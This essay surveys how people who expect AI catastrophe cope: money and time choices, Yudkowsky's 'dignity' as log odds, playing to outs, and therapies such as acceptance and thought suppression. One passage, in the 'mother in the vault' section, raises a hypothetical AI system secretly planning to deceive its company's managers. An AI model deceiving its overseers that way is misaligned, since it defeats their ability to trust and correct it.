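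Such people seem to be rare. Business Insider asked its newsletter readers in 2026 whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving, and 94% of the roughly 200 who replied said they would keep saving, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. But those readers were reacting to Musk's promise of abundance, and people who expect a catastrophe might answer differently.

Impartial and partial concern also lead to different choices about how to use the money. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who can improve the outcome by spending now has reason to do so, because money will have less influence later. An altruist might therefore give the $10,000 to AI safety research. But if she is married, her husband will share the poverty if the world goes on, and he may think her p(doom) is far too high.

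### Hours for work and hours at home

Partial and impartial concern disagree most about how to spend time. Suppose a mother could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion by spending her evenings on AI safety for a year. Eight billion people with 40 years left each have 320 billion years of life between them, so her evenings would save 320 years of life in expectation, even without counting future generations. She and her husband have 45 years left each and their two children have 75 each, or 240 years in all, so if she counts only her family, her evenings would save less than eight seconds. Even if she lowered the risk a thousand times as much, her family would gain only about two hours.

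The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, but the ratio between the two answers doesn't depend on it. Partial concern alone gives almost every parent a reason to go home and leave the work to others, and if they all do, all their children are in more danger. Parents face the same problem with air pollution, which is why they support laws that bind everyone. This problem also explains how the mother and the altruist can sign the same petition and then disagree about what she should do that evening.

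Mowshowitz thinks that having children reduces a person's work less than this suggests, because people can do only so much creative work in a day. He can think of very few people whose work on AI might be important enough to make him reconsider his advice to have children. He also warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making the systems more capable, which makes things worse. If he is right, many of the extra hours these people work do harm.

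Several people have left the industry because of the danger. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* names Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Alex Turner and Jacob Coxon, who left Google and Anthropic, respectively, in 2026. Here the two kinds of concern may again favor the same choice. A researcher who believes that her own work is making AI more dangerous can protect both her son and strangers by stopping, which also frees her evenings.

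## Coping by continuing to work against the odds

A researcher who quits an AI company because of the danger may want to spend her career making AI safer instead. That is hard to do if she thinks humanity has a one in a thousand chance of surviving. Even if she and many colleagues doubled that chance with years of effort, everyone would still almost certainly die.

Yudkowsky considered it obvious in "Death with Dignity" (April 2022) that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. He thought people who set their hearts on survival would become discouraged, so he suggested a goal they could reach, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so people would do the same work as before but take their satisfaction from improving the odds a little, without expecting to win.

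Yudkowsky published the post on April 1 as an announcement from his research institute, MIRI, and many readers wondered whether he was joking. A colleague explained, in a reply that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and the closing lines were jokes. Jeffrey Ladish, who answered the post in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days. But views within MIRI varied, and five of its researchers surveyed the year before gave estimates of the risk ranging from 66% to 98%.

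### What one bit is worth

The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. At a 50% chance of survival the odds are 1 to 1, and at 0.1% they are 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2, the unit is called a bit, and gaining one bit doubles the odds.

Raising a chance from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the odds from 1/999 to 1/499, a factor of 2.002, or almost exactly one bit. Raising it from 50% to 67% changes the odds from 1 to about 2, which is also about one bit. In general, one bit doubles the odds, which turns a chance p into 2p/(1 + p). The last column below shows how many more of today's eight billion people would survive, in expectation.

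| Chance of survival | After gaining one bit | Extra survivors in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8 million |
| 1% | 2% | 78 million |
| 10% | 18% | 655 million |
| 50% | 67% | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 95% | 379 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 40 million |

Doubling the odds of survival counts as one bit whatever the starting chance, but it saves about 167 times as many people starting from 50% as from 0.1%. Bits are therefore a poor measure of the good someone has done, and Yudkowsky doesn't use them to decide how hard to work. He writes that he fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort made the most difference then, and that he burned himself out to some degree. Now that he thinks the chance is close to zero, he tries a little less hard and feels he can be kind to himself.

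The measure does make progress visible. Yudkowsky jokes about doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", which is how the top row of the table looks to anyone who rounds to whole percentages. Bits also give a fairer idea of what early work contributes. Suppose survival requires ten separate things to go right, each with a 50% chance. The chance that all ten do is about 0.1%. Someone who makes one of them certain doubles this to 0.2% and adds about eight million expected survivors. Someone who does the same for the last of the ten, when the other nine are settled, raises the chance from 50% to 100% and adds four billion. Their contributions were equally necessary, and only the order was different. As long as the chance is small, each such doubling counts as about one bit. (The resemblance ends near the top, because certainty is infinitely many bits away.)

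Bits can mislead a person choosing between risky plans. Orthonormal's advice to move the zero point leaves every choice unchanged, including choices between gambles, because it only shifts the scale. Using log odds can change those choices because it alters the relative sizes of gains and losses. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a plan is equally likely to raise it to 0.8% or lower it to 0.001%. The overall chance with the plan is 0.4%, four times as high as without it. But the good result is a gain of three bits and the bad result is a loss of more than six and a half, so a person who averages the bits will see a loss of nearly two and reject the plan. She should work out the overall chance before converting it to bits, which gives a gain of two.

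*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a LessWrong post ("EU" is expected utility), argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying to save it is still worth as much, in expectation, as saving a planet's civilization. With Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, an extra 0.1% chance of survival is worth 10^13 lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. The post advises readers to feel the blow when their estimate gets worse, then go on choosing by expected value. The arithmetic is sound, but feelings hardly respond to such numbers. Yudkowsky wanted to give people something their feelings could respond to, and he joked that anyone who earns humanity one point of dignity personally earns a hundred.

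### Comfortable assumptions and desperate acts

Someone with a clever scheme for saving the world may reason that he should assume it will work, since everyone will die if it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks this is a way of escaping unpleasant thoughts. People who do it rarely stop at one assumption, and they assume away each new discouraging fact they meet. After five assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%.

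They also overrate the scheme. Yudkowsky guesses that in a field this new, a plan that looks certain to work even to him has perhaps a 50% chance, and one that looks 40% likely has practically none. Meanwhile, the scheme takes money and people away from more realistic work. If humanity survives, he expects it will be because something turned out easier than anyone had reason to think, and some people had kept facing the facts and were ready to use the opportunity.

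Desperation can also make lying, or even violence, seem justified. Yudkowsky answers that such acts wouldn't save the world, so people who commit them would give up their ethics and lose anyway. Exaggerating how much hope there is to raise money, for example, would teach everyone to distrust the people who understood the danger, just when they most needed to be believed. He also advises against running through the streets wailing, because it would make the belief look foolish, but he doesn't object to a breakdown in one's bedroom or with a trusted friend.

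One reader replied that nothing matters more than preserving humanity, so people should break an ethical rule whenever doing so would improve the odds of survival by even one in 100,000. Another pointed out that most people's guesses about gains this small are wrong, often even about whether the effect is good or bad. That is a strong reason not to lie for a tiny gain. It is also a problem for researchers who measure their work by how much it improves the odds, because a researcher who can't tell whether a lie would help by one in 100,000 often can't tell whether her next paper would either.

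### Two people who wanted to keep hoping

A LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU rejected this approach, beginning with an expletive. AI_WAIFU thought that aiming for dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the odds. AI_WAIFU wanted a lavish science-fiction future and wouldn't work nearly as hard for anything less, and didn't want to look back on having had such a modest goal if humanity did survive. AI_WAIFU planned to think carefully about the next move, play some rousing anime music and get to work.

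This attitude can also keep people committed to a goal after the evidence has turned against it. Another reader imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine and can't bear to give up such an enormous prize, however bad the evidence gets, although he might have managed to build a flying car. A colleague of Yudkowsky's liked both attitudes, and thought that dignity helps people who might lose touch with reality, while defiance helps those who might lose their motivation. The colleague suggested trying both and keeping whichever works.

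Ladish tried to combine realism with hope, using an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit her losses will usually just lose more slowly. Good players look for their "outs", the draws or opponents' failures that would still let them win, and play as though one will happen. Justis Mills, a Magic player who reviewed a later essay on these ideas, gives the example of a plan that needs a 10% event and then an independent 30% chance. The plan would win only 3% of the time, but it's the right way to play if a cautious defense would win 1%.

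Ladish says he recommends the same strategy as Yudkowsky, but with a different mindset. When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. This made him think of someone peaceful and resigned, whereas a losing Magic player stays alert until the game is over. Thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning, and he believes he can do this while being realistic about the odds.

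### Nobody knows all the outs

Several of Ladish's readers objected that a Magic player can list her outs because she knows the cards and the rules. In life, they said, people don't know all the ways things could still go well, and what looks like a way out may not be one. One reader suggested imagining someone screaming "you do not know all your outs" until it sinks in.

People can damage chances of survival that they never noticed. Suppose there are ten ways for humanity to survive, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. A woman who knows of only one thinks the total chance is 1%. She finds a drastic plan that would triple the chance of the one she knows but halve the chance of each of the others. She thinks the plan would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 3%, but it would actually lower that chance from 10% to 7.5%. She can make this mistake without consciously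 believing that nobody else will find a solution, if she forgets to ask whether someone might.

Ladish answered that finding an out is hard, but no harder than increasing dignity as Yudkowsky defines it. He expects that in most worlds where humanity wins, someone found a way to win and worked toward it. He said he knew of no outs, so he was working on things an out would probably need and hoping someone would find one. He saw nothing wrong with working on one necessary part of a plan, even if the other parts probably wouldn't come together in time.

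He also thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had hurt the researcher's motivation. The reader who had raised the objection largely agreed, but added that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many helpful ones. Someone else doubted that the advice would work for a large group, because a hundred people who each played to their own outs, with nobody in charge, might often get in one another's way.

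Ladish's card-game analogy is weaker after this exchange. A player who knows of no outs can't play to them, so for now he can only learn more and make himself useful in many possible futures, which is roughly what Yudkowsky recommends. Ruby (2025) makes a similar point in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*. He doubts that many people can stay motivated by something they consider very unlikely. They might instead aim to play to their outs as well as possible, but he thinks that would amount to pursuing dignity. He also worries that people looking for outs will feel they need a complete plan for victory, when it may be more useful to get better at seeing what happens inside an AI, or at least to talk to governments.

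### The mother in the vault

In *Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World: Against Motivation Via Dignity Points*, LessWrong user TurnTrout asks readers to imagine their own mother trapped in a vault. TurnTrout argues that someone who wants to get her out will look for plans that would free her, which is different from looking for dignified plans. TurnTrout adds that the vault also holds a father, a brother and the rest of the planet.

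By Yudkowsky's definition, the two searches lead to the same plan, because the most dignified plan is whichever gives her the best chance. Ruby replies that they differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. But Yudkowsky also recommends relying on the ordinary sense of "dignity", because it usually gives the right answer faster than a calculation. In one of his examples, managers at an AI company get a highly speculative warning that their system might be planning to deceive them, and they carry on because nobody can be sure and rivals are close behind. He thinks humanity would die with more dignity in that case than if nobody had warned them. Perhaps it would, but a daughter outside the vault would not be satisfied with having warned the guard.

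One of Ladish's readers defended the shortcut, arguing that when two plans both seem to have a 0% chance of success, people may still be able to tell which is more dignified, perhaps rating one at three units of dignity and the other at four. This would help if their sense of dignity were a good guide to tiny differences in the odds. Nobody has shown that it is, and people may simply prefer the plan that looks nobler.

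Ruby found TurnTrout's essay too much like a pep talk and suspected that its defiance was a kind of denial. He had been in a similar position when his wife was diagnosed with cancer. He did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't look back and think of something else that might have helped. She was well five years later. He isn't sure whether his motive was closer to Yudkowsky's or TurnTrout's.

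His uncertainty is understandable, since he wanted his wife to live and also wanted to have done everything he could for her. TurnTrout's version starts with a few loved ones and then adds everyone else, so people grieving for someone in particular may find it easier to feel than log odds. A mother frightened for her son can use it without first learning to feel anything about eight billion strangers.

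### Acting for the worlds where effort matters

In 2026, Rodriguez told Spencer Greenberg about another approach. She divides possible worlds into three groups: those in which humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those in which it was never in danger, and those in which what people do could make the difference. She feels sad about the worlds in which nothing could have helped, lets go of them, and acts as if she is in one where she can help.

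A researcher choosing between projects can plan as if she is in a world where her effort matters, even if she probably isn't. This sounds like the error Yudkowsky warned of, because she too is acting on an assumption that may well be false, but it doesn't change which project she should choose. Suppose she assigns a 60% probability to worlds that are doomed whatever she does, 30% to worlds that are safe whatever she does, and 10% to worlds where effort matters. In the last group, one project would raise the chance of survival by two percentage points and another by one. Overall, the first project adds 0.2 points and the second 0.1. The first is still better when she ignores the other 90%, because those worlds contribute equally to both totals.

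The man with the clever scheme can make the same calculation about the worlds in which his scheme works. The calculation would be valid if his scheme did no harm in the other worlds and no other plan could help in them. Usually neither is true. Rodriguez doesn't assume that any particular plan will work, so she has reason to care about other people's plans as well as her own. Her sadness about the doomed worlds also reminds her that they may be likely.

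The researcher would make his mistake if she kept narrowing the group. If she also assumes that governments will cooperate and that her favorite technique will work, and each has an independent 20% chance, the group's probability falls from 10% to 0.4%.

The method is also less reliable for deciding how much to work, because an evening of research matters in only one of the three groups of worlds, while an evening with her son is good in all of them. If she acts as if the 10% were certain, she will overvalue research tenfold relative to time with him, by her own estimate. She will also undervalue savings, which matter a great deal in the safe worlds she is ignoring. Rodriguez's approach can help someone choose a project and find meaning in it, but it doesn't justify giving up evenings with her son to work.

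### How much hope people need

Greenberg replied to Rodriguez that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone who isn't certain has something to hope for. Yudkowsky could accept both statements. He allows for unexpected good luck but advises against becoming emotionally invested in a reward that people probably won't get. He assumes hope for survival will end in disappointment or tempt people to deceive themselves.

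A LessWrong user defended Yudkowsky by comparing three ways to keep going when success seems out of reach. People could change their psychology, which is very hard; change their beliefs, which the user calls hope; or change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes. The user thinks a false belief does more damage than a slightly wrong goal, because beliefs are connected and one error spreads to others. The user adds that soldiers in a hopeless battle decide to fight to their last breath rather than persuade themselves that a miracle will save them.

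In that argument, hope is a mistaken estimate. Ladish instead uses the word as many patients do when they know a treatment works for one person in twenty and still look forward to getting well. AI_WAIFU similarly needs an exciting future to work toward, whatever its probability. Rodriguez needs only some chance that her efforts matter, and she allows herself to feel sad about the rest. The LessWrong post *dying with whimsy* involves less hope than any of them. It advises people to stop caring that they will die and try to live a good life anyway, though it calls the urge to do something about AI reasonable and probably worth following.

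So far, the only evidence on whether people can work hard for something they consider very unlikely is individual testimony. "Death with Dignity" brought one reader to tears and finally persuaded another to start working on alignment. A third thought that giving up the pretense of success made life more joyful and creative, but TurnTrout replied that this had been true only at some times in his life. Ladish was very confident that the idea of dignity was counterproductive for him. He was somewhat confident that playing to his outs (focusing on the ways success was still possible) was useful for him and people like him, but not very confident that it would suit people in general.

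The commenters chose to post on a forum where many people already worked on AI or wanted to, and most were describing a first reaction. Someone who started alignment research after reading Yudkowsky might have started a month later anyway. People can still try an approach for a few weeks and see how much they get done, though a productive month may be due more to a new colleague or better sleep. Yudkowsky has since written about other ways of staying sane.

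## Coping by accepting the feelings, and coping by not dwelling on them

A researcher who has settled on a project still has hours away from work, such as breakfast with a son who she thinks may not grow up. People who have written about such moments give conflicting advice. Some tell her to accept her grief and carry on while feeling it. Others tell her that she can believe the danger is real without feeling bad about it most of the time. They disagree mainly about whether putting a terrible fact out of mind is lying to oneself.

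### Making room for the grief

Ruby gave alarmed LessWrong readers some quick advice in 2022 and a fuller answer in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). There he compares the feeling to having a loved one with a terminal illness, who has a few years left and no effective treatment. But in this case he and everyone he could ever love have the illness too, so he can't console himself that the people he cares about will live on. It hurts more because he had expected science to defeat aging and looked forward to living for thousands of years. He had also become a father the year before, and he doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence. His wife wrote to the baby that they might not be able to offer her a good world but hoped to offer her a good childhood.

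One reader found the comparison with cancer odd, because doctors have seen many patients die of cancer but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Ruby guesses that humanity's chance of survival might be 3% or 5%. Another reader thought the advice would change substantially for someone whose p(doom) is 20%. A closer comparison for that person would be a serious illness that most patients survive.

Ruby thinks people avoid true beliefs mainly because those beliefs hurt, so anyone who wants to face the facts has to get good at having unpleasant feelings. He sees two legitimate ways to change a feeling, making one's beliefs truer and changing the world. A woman frightened by a report about AI could legitimately feel better by finding a mistake in it or by doing something to reduce the danger. It would be illegitimate for her to feel better by deciding that somebody clever must be handling the problem,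 or by playing an addictive video game every evening to avoid dealing with the cause of her fear. Ruby doesn't object to a gratitude journal, because it adds good things to think about without removing the bad ones.

Often neither legitimate way works, and then he advises letting the feeling stay. He thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion and can have several at once. He calls fighting a feeling "Struggle" and making space for it "Acceptance", and he has a tattoo on his wrist to remind him of Acceptance. He accepts that he feels awful and that he needn't drop everything to feel better, but he still wants to prevent the catastrophe. So he goes on enjoying meals, music and time with his daughter, though thoughts of doom sometimes make them a bit worse. He finds the thoughts are more likely to recede when he doesn't fight them.

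Ruby also distinguishes "harvesting" value, or enjoying it now, from "sowing", or preparing to enjoy it later. Most of the value may lie in the future, but he gives several reasons to harvest some today. People need fun and company to work well, the future may not come, and someone who never enjoys anything may forget what she is trying to save. If doom is likely and nobody can prevent it, people should in theory harvest more now. Suppose an evening of study would give a student three times as much satisfaction later as an evening with friends would give her now. Studying is worth 1.2 evenings with friends if she has a 40% chance of living to enjoy it, but only 0.9 if the chance is 30%. Ruby thinks such sums matter less than what each person needs to stay healthy. He also argues against throwing away whatever value remains, since someone who lost $999,000 of $1 million in a fire wouldn't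 burn the last $1,000.

### Sabien's victory condition and Duleba's grieving

In *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), Duncan Sabien describes a theory that people feel okay only while they have a plan and expect it to work. Many people's plans require at least another 30 years of life, so short timelines make them unworkable. Sabien had often advised middle school students not to make their happiness depend on a parent admitting to having been unfair, because that might never happen. He similarly advises adults not to make theirs depend on survival, but to choose a "victory condition" they control, such as having done the best they could with what they had. He thinks he will probably die before his child's twelfth birthday, and he has grieved over it. But he doesn't feel broken, because he can still succeed at trying his best.

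This is close to Yudkowsky's proposal that people work for dignity, and one commenter, Logan Strohl, found a version of it self-deceptive. In the comments on *A Way To Be Okay*, people discussed a story by the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard about a man in love with a princess he can't marry. He could persuade himself that a rich brewer's widow would suit him just as well. Sabien calls this "becoming dead" and rejects it. He eventually agreed that people should be ready to act like Kierkegaard's "knight of infinite resignation", who keeps loving the princess but gives up hope of having her. So a father can still want, more than anything, for his child to grow up, and judge himself only by what he did about it. This won't help people who never believe they have done their best.

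Gretta Duleba wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) alongside Sabien's essay. She was a therapist for years before she joined MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. She tells readers to separate what they can control from what they can't. Nearly everyone has little control over the fate of humanity, and people who refuse to accept this tend to become anxious, angry or depressed.

Duleba thinks accepting that AI may end humanity means actively grieving. She pictures the future she used to expect and what she loved about it, and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Then she pictures the future she now believes in, including any parts of it that come as a relief, and lets the rage and sadness build until they subside. Afterward she stretches, drinks some water, rests and gets on with her life. She repeats this whenever she needs to. In *For every ailment under the sun*, a speech for a secular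 solstice celebration, she says that when she looks straight at the thought of her three children's lives being cut short, she can barely breathe. But she can't physically keep that up for long. The feeling peaks and recedes, and she notices that her children are still here.

One reader of Duleba's essay respected the advice but was still not okay. He craved ignorance, envied his wife for never having heard of any of this, and thought he should leave LessWrong for good. Another reader said acceptance doesn't require grief, only the single step of saying that all is well and moving on.

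*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* quotes Johannes Mayer, who found he could think calmly about doom, with all the reasons for it clear in his mind, once he stopped wanting the bad feeling to go away and stopped grasping at hope. He kept working against the danger. He had noticed the change only that day and thought it might be a fluke. Ruby isn't sure he would want such peace, because the world is in a bad way and it seems appropriate to feel bad about it. He also thinks that someone who accepts a feeling in order to make it stop is still fighting it, though he admits that this sometimes works for him anyway.

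### Acceptance therapy for people in real danger

Ruby's approach is his own version of several therapies, including acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which the University of Sheffield describes as a mixture of cognitive behavioral therapy, acceptance and mindfulness. In ordinary cognitive behavioral therapy, patients often examine whether a distressing thought is rational. This helps a healthy person who fears that every headache is a tumor more than it helps someone who has a tumor. ACT doesn't assume that great distress is abnormal, according to *The role of psychological flexibility in relation to health outcomes* (2025). It aims to help people stay present and act on their values, whatever they are feeling. A mother who thinks "he won't live to grow up" while reading to her son would notice the thought, let her chest tighten, and keep reading.

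Motor neuron disease is a hard test for ACT because it is fatal and therapy can't cure it. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy plus usual care for improving quality of life* (Gould, McDermott and Thompson, 2024) reports a British trial that randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus up to eight one-hour sessions of ACT. The Mental Elf reports that six months later the ACT group's quality of life was 0.46 standard deviations higher than the other group's. If scores follow a bell curve, a random patient from the ACT group would have a better quality of life than a random patient from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the therapy did nothing. The benefit remained at nine months. But the other group had no extra sessions of any kind, so some of the benefit may have come from time with a sympathetic person.

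Trials with cancer patients give similar results. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 randomized trials with a total of only 711 participants. A separate analysis of 488 people with advanced cancer found less anxiety and depression and a better quality of life, but no less pain.

Fawson, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and commitment therapy processes and their association with distress in cancer*, describe the effects of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) as small and say that nobody is sure how it works. They also combined studies of how patients' distress varies with the attitudes ACT teaches. Patients with more of each attitude tended to be less distressed, with correlations of −0.24 for acceptance, −0.39 for awareness of the present and −0.48 for self-compassion. Squaring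 these correlations shows that the attitudes are associated with about 6%, 15% and 23% of the variation in distress. Self-compassion therefore seems to matter more than acceptance, although less distressed patients may find both easier.

None of these trials involved people afraid of AI, but the findings probably transfer better than most because the therapy doesn't depend on showing that the fear is exaggerated. A person with a p(doom) of 90% and a therapist who thinks it should be 1% could still work together. This kind of therapy might have helped the anxious woman whose therapist treated her fear as irrational. It is less clear how much people gain from practicing acceptance on their own after reading an essay.

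### Refusing to be grim all the time

In an essay from about ten years ago, Nate Soares describes a "grim-o-meter," an internal gauge of grimness that he thinks many people feel obliged to set by the state of the world. The gauge has only a few settings, he argues, so with billions of people suffering and humanity's future in danger, anyone who sets it honestly will be stuck at the maximum. Setting it by changes in the news would make a person's mood swing with distant events that hardly affect daily life. Soares prefers to set it by the task at hand, turning it up when the work gets hard and down when there is a chance to rest. He sees nothing wrong with looking at how bad things are, feeling determined, and then having a very pleasant picnic.

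This fits his advice to decide how much to care by multiplying instead of by feeling. But he makes it sound as if people can stop their mood from following the state of the world whenever they like. One reader who couldn't do so asked for help, and someone suggested checking for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it, when the feeling may only show other people that one cares.

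Yudkowsky has a similar view but is much less hopeful about teaching it. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he answers journalists and readers who ask how he copes with the end of the world. As a fiction writer, he thinks it is a cliché for a character to go mad as the world ends, and he doesn't want to write such a character or be one.

Yudkowsky also tries not to make the end of the world about himself. Long ago he met someone who expected to build AGI and who soon afterward began agonizing over having almost destroyed the world. The man had come nowhere near doing so, but Yudkowsky thinks that even if he had, his guilt would have been a way of staying at the center of the story. As a teenager, Yudkowsky himself tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He worked out what he had done wrong and changed how he thought, but he didn't make a show of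 regret.

His third method is to decide to stay sane, which he explains by describing how he sometimes gets out of bed. He puts an image of himself getting up in the place in his mind that holds his next movements, and a few seconds later he lets it happen. The image feels like a prediction, because the brain uses some of the same machinery to expect things and to control movement, but he treats it as a plan. He doesn't try to convince himself that he is likelier to get up than past mornings suggest, because he would consider that lying to himself. He thinks sanity works in much the same way. People who keep telling themselves that it would be only natural to fall apart at the next piece of bad news are planning to do so, and they may carry out the plan when the news comes, so he leaves that reaction out of his own plans.

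Yudkowsky's method applies only to foolish or dramatic things that people do because they expect to do them. He doesn't claim that it prevents suffering. A hand on a hot stove hurts whatever the person expects, and he thinks people whose trouble lies in their brain chemistry may need medication. No one has tested the method, but it resembles a treatment for rumination in which patients plan in advance what they will do when they notice the warning signs. Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the essay, said it had helped him realize he could choose not to be melodramatic. Kaj Sotala objected that some people won't know what a sane response would be.

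### Living in the slow world

Sarah, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, goes further and defends what she calls a form of denial. Since learning how fast AI might advance, she has lived in two worlds. In the Fast World, everything may be over or unrecognizable within a few years, and she can stay there for only minutes or hours before her mind snaps back. In the Slow World, she has as much time as she ever did. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but live in the Slow World.

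Her main reason is other people. If a friend gets engaged, Sarah wants to share their hope of a marriage lasting decades. If someone she loves dies, she wants to feel the pain of many years without them. She can't do either properly while silently counting down. She also fears that the Fast World would make her pity everyone else, and that teenagers on their way to school would look to her like swimmers struggling against a wave they can't see. This would be arrogant if she is wrong about AI, and she doesn't want to see people that way even if she is right. People who think they have little time may also spend money, drink or sleep with someone and regret it later. And she likes her slow life, including three cups of coffee in bed on Sundays.

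Sarah isn't looking after herself so that she can work harder, and she doesn't want her friends' happiness to matter less because something bigger may happen. Her defense of caring more about the people close to her therefore doesn't depend on how useful friendship is, and someone with no interest in moral theory could easily understand it.

### Whether looking away is a lie

Ruby asks whether a person who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than one who doesn't believe in it. He has a point about action, since a belief that never comes to mind can't affect what anyone does. But people can know something without thinking about it. A man can forget his mortgage during dinner without deceiving himself, though he would be deceiving himself if he stopped opening the bank's letters, or if he told his wife that the debt was half its real size and believed it.

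By that standard, Soares and Yudkowsky aren't advising self-deception, because both go on thinking about the danger and neither changes his estimate of it to feel better. One commenter accused Yudkowsky of using avoidance and contempt to stay stable, because he dismisses journalists who ask how he copes. That may be unfair, but someone who has learned to call every strong reaction a cliché could use that habit to brush off an awkward question.

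Sarah openly advises self-deception. She wants to "really believe" in the long future and to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. How much self-deception she needs depends on her p(doom). If she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe during the next few decades, AI probably won't prevent the long marriage she wants to celebrate, and she can look forward to it honestly. If she thinks the chance is 95%, she would have to forget what she believes in order to look forward to it.

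Ruby is more sympathetic to her than his principles suggest. He thinks it is good to put painful feelings aside for a while but bad to always try to avoid them, and he thinks her approach might help someone enjoy a picnic. But he would rather people learned to value relationships that might not last than pretended they will last.

People can also deceive themselves by looking at doom too much. Ruby admits he feels drawn to a higher p(doom), because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and someone without hope can't be disappointed. He also warns that depression makes every prediction gloomier. Still, he has chosen to be what he calls a "Looker", someone who would rather look at doom too much than too little.

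### What happens when people try not to think about something

The idea that pushing thoughts away makes them stronger owes much to the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who in 1987 asked people not to think about a white bear. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, describes the usual procedure. Two groups spend several minutes in a laboratory and signal whenever they think of the bear, and for part of the session one group tries not to think of it. That group usually thinks of the bear less while trying, but often thinks of it more than the other group after stopping. To explain this rebound, Wegner proposed that one mental process takes effort and finds other things to think about, while another checks for the bear without effort. When people stop trying, the checking continues and keeps the bear in mind.

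Niczyporuk finds only weak evidence that suppressing thoughts is harmful, though many therapists concluded that it is. Experiments have tested for a rebound, in which suppressed thoughts later return more often. In one analysis of many such experiments, 46% of the results went in the opposite direction, and the rebound was no longer statistically significant after correcting for small-study bias. Surveys do link suppression with depression and anxiety, but the most common questionnaire also measures how often unwanted thoughts intrude. When researchers separate the two, the intrusions generally account for the link.

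Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested thought suppression on people's own fears. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults from 16 countries listed events they feared, hoped for or thought routine, with a reminder word for each. In training, they saw some of these words for four seconds at a time and had to recognize the event, then stop themselves from imagining it. One group of 61 did this with eight of their fears, and a control group of 59 did it with eight neutral events. Participants repeated this 36 times for each event over three days, for a total of about 19 minutes.

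| | Stopped fears | Stopped neutral thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Right after training | Less worry, depression and negative feeling; greater well-being | Less worry and negative feeling |
| Three months later | Less depression | Less worry |

There was no sign that suppressed fears rebounded. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears found them more vivid afterward, but five said the same of fears they had not suppressed. The most anxious people benefited most from suppression. Some participants also practiced imagining events they hoped for, but this helped their mental health no more than imagining routine events, which is a little discouraging for people who comfort themselves by imagining a good future.

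The benefit over the control group was modest. On a combined measure of mental health, it was barely statistically significant right after training. Three months later it had disappeared in the sample as a whole, though anxious people still seemed to benefit. Niczyporuk knows of no other experiment on how suppressing personally important thoughts affects mental health.

The study also applies to some fears about AI better than others. Each fear had to be about a single event that could happen in the participant's own life within two years, at a particular time and place. A mother who keeps picturing her son's last hour has this kind of fear, but a general sense that there is no future is much harder to stop on cue.

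Mamat and Anderson's training has some bearing on the argument about self-deception, because participants didn't have to believe that the events they feared wouldn't happen. They acknowledged each fear before they stopped imagining it, and three months later they remembered the suppressed fears as well as the others. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2025) explains that people in the experiments behind the training also have to keep looking at the reminder, so they can't succeed by turning away. The training is much closer to Soares's picnic than to Sarah's wish to delude herself.

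### Denial, exposure and worry at a set time

Studies of denial among cancer patients come closer to what Sarah does, but their results conflict. *Experiential Avoidance in Advanced Cancer* describes two of them. In the first, which followed people with lung cancer over time, patients who moderately denied their illness were less anxious and depressed than those who hardly denied it. In the second, a survey of 350 people with newly diagnosed incurable cancers, those who reported more denial were more anxious and depressed. The first study measured denial with an 11-part interview, partly scored by a clinician, while the second used just two questions, asked at one point in time. Those two questions may mostly identify people who are trying to deny their illness and failing.

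Even if moderate denial helps patients feel better, it may be riskier when the threat is AI, because a patient in moderate denial still has doctors tracking the tumor. Niczyporuk warns that completely suppressing a distressing subject can leave people unprepared for a real threat, and she thinks suppressing it briefly, in a particular situation, is probably safer. A father who stops picturing catastrophe at bedtime risks very little, but if he never thinks about it, he may miss a chance to do something useful.

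The best evidence for facing fears comes from exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly confront what frightens them. It works well for post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder, among other conditions. Therapists think avoidance keeps people from finding out whether a fear is accurate, and from getting used to the feeling. Only the second reason fully applies to AI. A woman who is afraid of dogs can pet 20 of them and learn that they don't bite, but nobody can check a fear of superintelligence through repeated encounters with it. Someone who fears AI can still learn that the dread won't destroy them, as Duleba did.

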